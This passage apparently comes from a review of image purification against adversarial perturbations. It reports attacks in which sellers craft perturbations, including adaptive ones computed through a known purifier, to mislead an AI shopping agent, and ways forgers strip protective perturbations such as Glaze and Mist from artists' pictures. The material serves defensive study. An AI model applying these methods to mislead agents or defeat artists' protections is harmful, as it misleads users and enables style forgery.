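The effect of hardening is clearer in a test on photographs containing text, with the perturbation budget held at 8/255. JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9 per cent robust accuracy against a set of perturbations hardened on qualities of 60 and above. Adding to the set one perturbation hardened on qualities down to 10 lowered this to 57.1 per cent. Because JPEG is so common, an attacker can therefore prepare for it without knowing that the agent uses it.

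### Noise level and what remains of the perturbation

Diffusion purifiers are not always better than filters. SSNI, which estimates how much noise to add to each input, kept 56.7 per cent against the hardened perturbations. DiffCAP, which also adapts its noise to the input, kept 31.7 per cent. Smooth perturbations hardly changed SSNI's estimate, so it added about as much noise to attacked photos as to clean ones. A fixed noise level with the same loss of clean accuracy did 18 points better than SSNI against the larger set of perturbations. Removing the attention mask from Divide-and-Conquer made no clear difference. The robustness seems to come from adding enough noise everywhere rather than from detecting attacks.

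Lin and colleagues also found that a median of 91 per cent of the smooth perturbations' squared length remained on the product photo after purification with Divide-and-Conquer. Yet the agent chose correctly on 87.5 per cent of pages against a set of eight perturbations, five of them smooth. As with the guided denoisers of Liao and colleagues, a perturbation can stop misleading the model even though it is still in the image.

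### When the seller knows the purifier

For the adaptive attack, Lin and colleagues computed gradients through the purifier and the agent's model on the page under test. They ran 60 steps, averaging over two noise draws at each step when the purifier was random. For each page, they made one unrestricted and one smooth perturbation, then counted the most damaging of these two and the best perturbation from the purifier-unaware attack. The table gives results on 60 pages.

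| Purifier | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy, purifier-unaware attack | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

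With JPEG or added noise, accuracy ended up below the 20 per cent that random picking would give. Divide-and-Conquer lost 30 points, almost as many as JPEG's 32, but it started much higher and still got more than half the pages right. Raising the noise outside the attention mask lowered clean accuracy by another 2.3 points and kept robust accuracy at 80.8 per cent.

Lin and colleagues describe the figures for diffusion purifiers under adaptive attack as upper bounds. This is reasonable, because robust accuracy can keep falling as other researchers improve the attack, as tests of DiffPure showed. To check whether 60 steps were enough, they continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart. This lowered the figure for the fixed-level purifier from 95 to 80 per cent, but the figure for Divide-and-Conquer only from 97.5 to 95 per cent.

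In the check that produced the second result, Divide-and-Conquer scored 97.5 per cent after 60 steps, compared with 57.5 per cent in the main test, so the check evidently used easier pages or a weaker form of the attack. The result is therefore weak evidence of how far the 57.5 per cent would fall with more steps. The 80.8 per cent score for the version with more noise is even less well supported, because Lin and colleagues report neither this check nor an adaptive test on new pages for that version.

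### The cost of resizing, and of time

Diffusion purifiers usually work at one fixed image size, often 256 × 256 pixels. Shrinking a photograph of a dog to that size does little harm, but a web agent also has to read text. Shrinking the 960 × 540 shop page to 256 × 256 reduces a letter 12 pixels high and 8 wide to about 6 pixels high and 2 wide, which is too small to read.

Lin and colleagues measured the damage on 250 questions from TextVQA, which tests how well a model answers questions about text in photographs. Divide-and-Conquer lowered accuracy on clean images by 35.7 points with resizing and by 4.0 points when run on tiles at the original size. On the shop pages, it lowered accuracy by 16.5 points with resizing and 3.0 points with original-size tiles.

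The 4.0-point loss depends on a vote over 20 purified copies of each image. Single copies lost an average of 10.8 points, because the purifier redraws small letters differently each time and sometimes gets them wrong. The losses were much larger with the second model, where resizing led to a loss of 58.8 points. Purifying at full size in tiles reduced this by 32.3 points, but still left a loss of about 26. That would be a serious problem for an agent that has to read prices, addresses or buttons.

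Speed is less of an obstacle than Seip and Hein feared, at least on the powerful graphics cards used here. Purifying a shop page once takes about a second, compared with 46 seconds for the 200-step version. The agent combines four purified copies, so it needs about four seconds per page. The vote over 20 copies would take nearly half a minute for each photograph with text.

### Perturbations that protect pictures

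A forger can imitate an artist's style by fine-tuning an open image generator on a small set of the artist's pictures. Some artists try to prevent this by adding a small change, called a protective perturbation, to each picture before publishing it. Technically, the artist is carrying out an adversarial attack, computing the perturbation on a source model and targeting the forger's generator.

The usual target is Stable Diffusion, a family of open generators. An encoder first compresses each picture into a shorter list of numbers, and a denoiser then works on that list. The tools Glaze and Mist attack the encoder, E. They look for a perturbation d that minimises

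distance between E(x + d) and t,

while x + d still looks like the original picture x. For Glaze, t is the encoding of the same picture redrawn in another style. For Mist, it is the encoding of an unrelated image. A generator that trains on the protected pictures should therefore learn the wrong style. A third tool, Anti-DreamBooth, raises the denoiser's error while simulating the forger's training.

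Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested all three against forgers who purify the pictures first. They protected 18 pictures by each of five historical and five living artists, then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these pictures. For each of ten prompts, five people compared an image from this generator with one from a generator trained on the unprotected originals. They judged separately which image had higher quality and which better fitted the artist's style. If purification worked perfectly, people would prefer the image from the generator trained on protected pictures half the time.

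The purifiers were easy to obtain. One only added random noise, and another was DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. The most effective, noisy upscaling, added noise and then enlarged the picture with a network trained to sharpen noisy images. The table averages the quality and style results over the ten artists.

| Purifier | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze 1.1.1 | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 26.5% | 14.2% |
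| Added noise | 25.9% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| DiffPure | 28.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Noisy upscaling | 44.5% | 40.5% | 43.5% |

Noisy upscaling removed most of the protection, though forgeries from unprotected art were still slightly better. It worked about equally well for historical and living artists, but much less well for some individual artists. For one living artist whose work was protected with Glaze, people preferred the quality of the purified forgery only 12 per cent of the time. Hönig and colleagues found that purification was least effective for artists whom the generator imitated badly even from unprotected pictures.

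They also report results for a forger who tries four purifiers, including a more complex one that needs access to the generator, and keeps the best result for each prompt. Success then averaged 54 to 58 per cent, and they conclude that a forger can match results from unprotected art. The 50 per cent benchmark doesn't apply to this test, because they used the same votes to pick the best result and to score it. If all four methods were as good as unprotected art and everyone voted at random, the best of four would score about 72 per cent, so the results for single purifiers are better evidence.

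Glaze's protection was weak even without a purifier. Hönig and colleagues calculated that Glaze's own evaluation implied a mimicry success rate of at most 10 per cent, but they measured 26.5 per cent. They attribute the difference to their training script, a standard one that differed from the Glaze team's in its software library, settings and version of Stable Diffusion, none of which the artist controls.

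The study used paid online workers as judges instead of artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part. It also covered only ten artists, which is too few to say much about which styles are most at risk.

### New versions and the makers' replies

Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2 came out after the user study. Hönig and colleagues tested noisy upscaling on both, using pictures by one artist with a cartoon-like style, and found that it still allowed close imitation. They did not repeat the user study, so the evidence here is example images.

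Hönig and colleagues also sent their findings to the toolmakers before publication. The Glaze team lists noisy upscaling as one of two known attacks on its tool and acknowledges that it significantly affected version 1.1. The team used what it learned to make version 2.1 more resistant. In a reply to the paper, it says that 2.1 protects better than earlier versions and that the attack's effect varies a good deal between styles and artists. The team first tested the attack with its own version of the upscaler. After the researchers shared their code, the team added new results and accepted that this code produced better images.

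Hönig and colleagues report no test of Glaze 2.1. They argue that a new version cannot protect pictures that are already online, and that forgers can adapt again.

### Purifying with a different model

Other protective perturbations are meant to prevent edits to a photograph, such as putting a person into a new scene. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested six of these on 2,100 editing tasks. They computed every perturbation on the editing version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255.

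The two purifiers, VAE-Trans and EditorClean, were trained without any protected images. VAE-Trans replaces Stable Diffusion's encoder with a copy trained to encode noisy pictures as if they were clean. EditorClean adds noise to the picture and then uses a different image generator, FLUX.1, to redraw the same scene without noise. FLUX.1 is a transformer, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses an older convolutional design.

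To measure success, Zhao and colleagues made the same edit to the purified picture and to the clean original, then compared the two results by

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / average squared pixel difference),

with pixel values from 0 to 1. Higher is better, and a gain of 3 means that the squared difference has halved. The table gives results for four of the six protections. The first column of figures shows what each purifier does to pictures without any protection, so it is roughly the best that the purifier can achieve.

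| Purifier | No protection | AdvPaint | DiffusionGuard | Mist | PhotoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.8 | 15.2 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| JPEG | 22.2 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 16.3 | 16.4 |
| GridPure | 16.6 | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| VAE-Trans | 17.6 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| EditorClean | 19.6 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 17.9 | 17.5 |

EditorClean gives the best edits of protected pictures and comes very close to its own limit against AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard. Mist and PhotoGuard are somewhat more resistant to it. JPEG does the least harm to unprotected pictures but leaves more of the protection in place. When Zhao and colleagues halved the perturbation budget to 8/255, JPEG did about as well as EditorClean against AdvPaint and better against DiffusionGuard, so a forger may not need a second generator.

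Zhao and colleagues credit EditorClean's success mainly to the mismatch between FLUX.1 and the model used to compute the perturbations. The table supports this only in part. GridPure, an earlier diffusion purifier from the Stable Diffusion family, scores lower than EditorClean, but it scores almost as low on unprotected pictures, so its low score comes from damaging the picture rather than failing to remove the protection. VAE-Trans, from the same family, also scores almost as well on protected pictures as on unprotected ones. FLUX.1 may simply be better at redrawing pictures.

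Changing the model doesn't always weaken the protection. When Zhao and colleagues edited the protected pictures without purifying them, the protections did about as much damage with Stable Diffusion 2.0 as with 1.5. A shared encoder may explain this. Hönig and colleagues note that versions 1.5 and 2.1 have the same encoder, and several of these protections attack it directly.

Larger differences between models seem to matter more. Five other editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, edited protected pictures about as well as clean ones, though the only evidence is a few example pictures, with no measurements. In a more careful test, Zhao and colleagues computed three protections on Step1X-Edit, a transformer-based editor, and purified the pictures with EditorClean, which is also transformer-based. PSNR rose from 17.7–20.1 to about 22.8. A purifier thus doesn't need a different kind of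 architecture from the source model, though these tests can't separate the effect of using a different model from that of adding noise and redrawing.

Zhao and colleagues also point out a difference between classifiers and generators. A classifier doesn't change the picture, so a perturbation that fails to fool a new classifier can still fool the old one. A generator that isn't fooled produces a new picture, largely without the perturbation. The forger can then use this picture with the model that the artist had protected the original against.

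Purified pictures can also be used to imitate an artist's style. In one test with three artists, an automatic classifier recognised the right style in 1 to 17 per cent of images from generators trained on protected art. When EditorClean purified the art before training, the figure was 98 to nearly 100 per cent, about the same as for unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues avoided such automatic scores because earlier work had found them unreliable for judging style.

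### The value of moving last

Let h(d, g) be the harm that a perturbation d does when it passes through a purifier g. If the perturbation comes first, the person who purifies can choose the g that suits it. If the purifier comes first, the attacker can choose d. Whatever h is,

max over d of [min over g of h(d, g)] ≤ min over g of [max over d of h(d, g)].

The left side is the harm when the purifier moves last, and the right side is the harm when the attacker does. Moving last is never a disadvantage, but the formula doesn't give the size of the advantage, which can be zero. With the four purifiers in Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests and the attacks prepared for them, the order of moves made no difference, because Laplace noise was the best purifier against the attack prepared for it, and that attack was also the strongest one against Laplace noise.

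A forger's advantage therefore comes largely from using purifiers that the toolmaker didn't prepare for. Glaze's developers had tested JPEG compression followed by upscaling. Hönig and colleagues replaced the compression with random noise and removed most of the protection. The specificity of perturbations helps a purifier here, because a protective perturbation has to work on every generator, training script and purifier that anyone may use later, while the forger needs only one combination on which it fails. The forger can also take a minute on each picture, accept some loss of detail, and check the result before using it.

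The agent is worse off on each of these points. It has to act within seconds, it has to keep small text legible, and it has no clean page for comparison. Specificity still helps it against perturbations that sellers made for the model without a purifier, as JPEG's success against PRAC showed. It gives little protection once a seller recomputes the perturbation, because the new one is specific to the purifier and the model together. Any protection a diffusion purifier still provides then has to come from secret random draws and from shrinking or redirecting the perturbation.

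An agent's developer can change the purifier after an attack becomes known, which protects the agent on every page it reads from then on. Artists can likewise replace a picture on their own site with one protected by a newer tool, but earlier copies may survive in archives and on forgers' computers.
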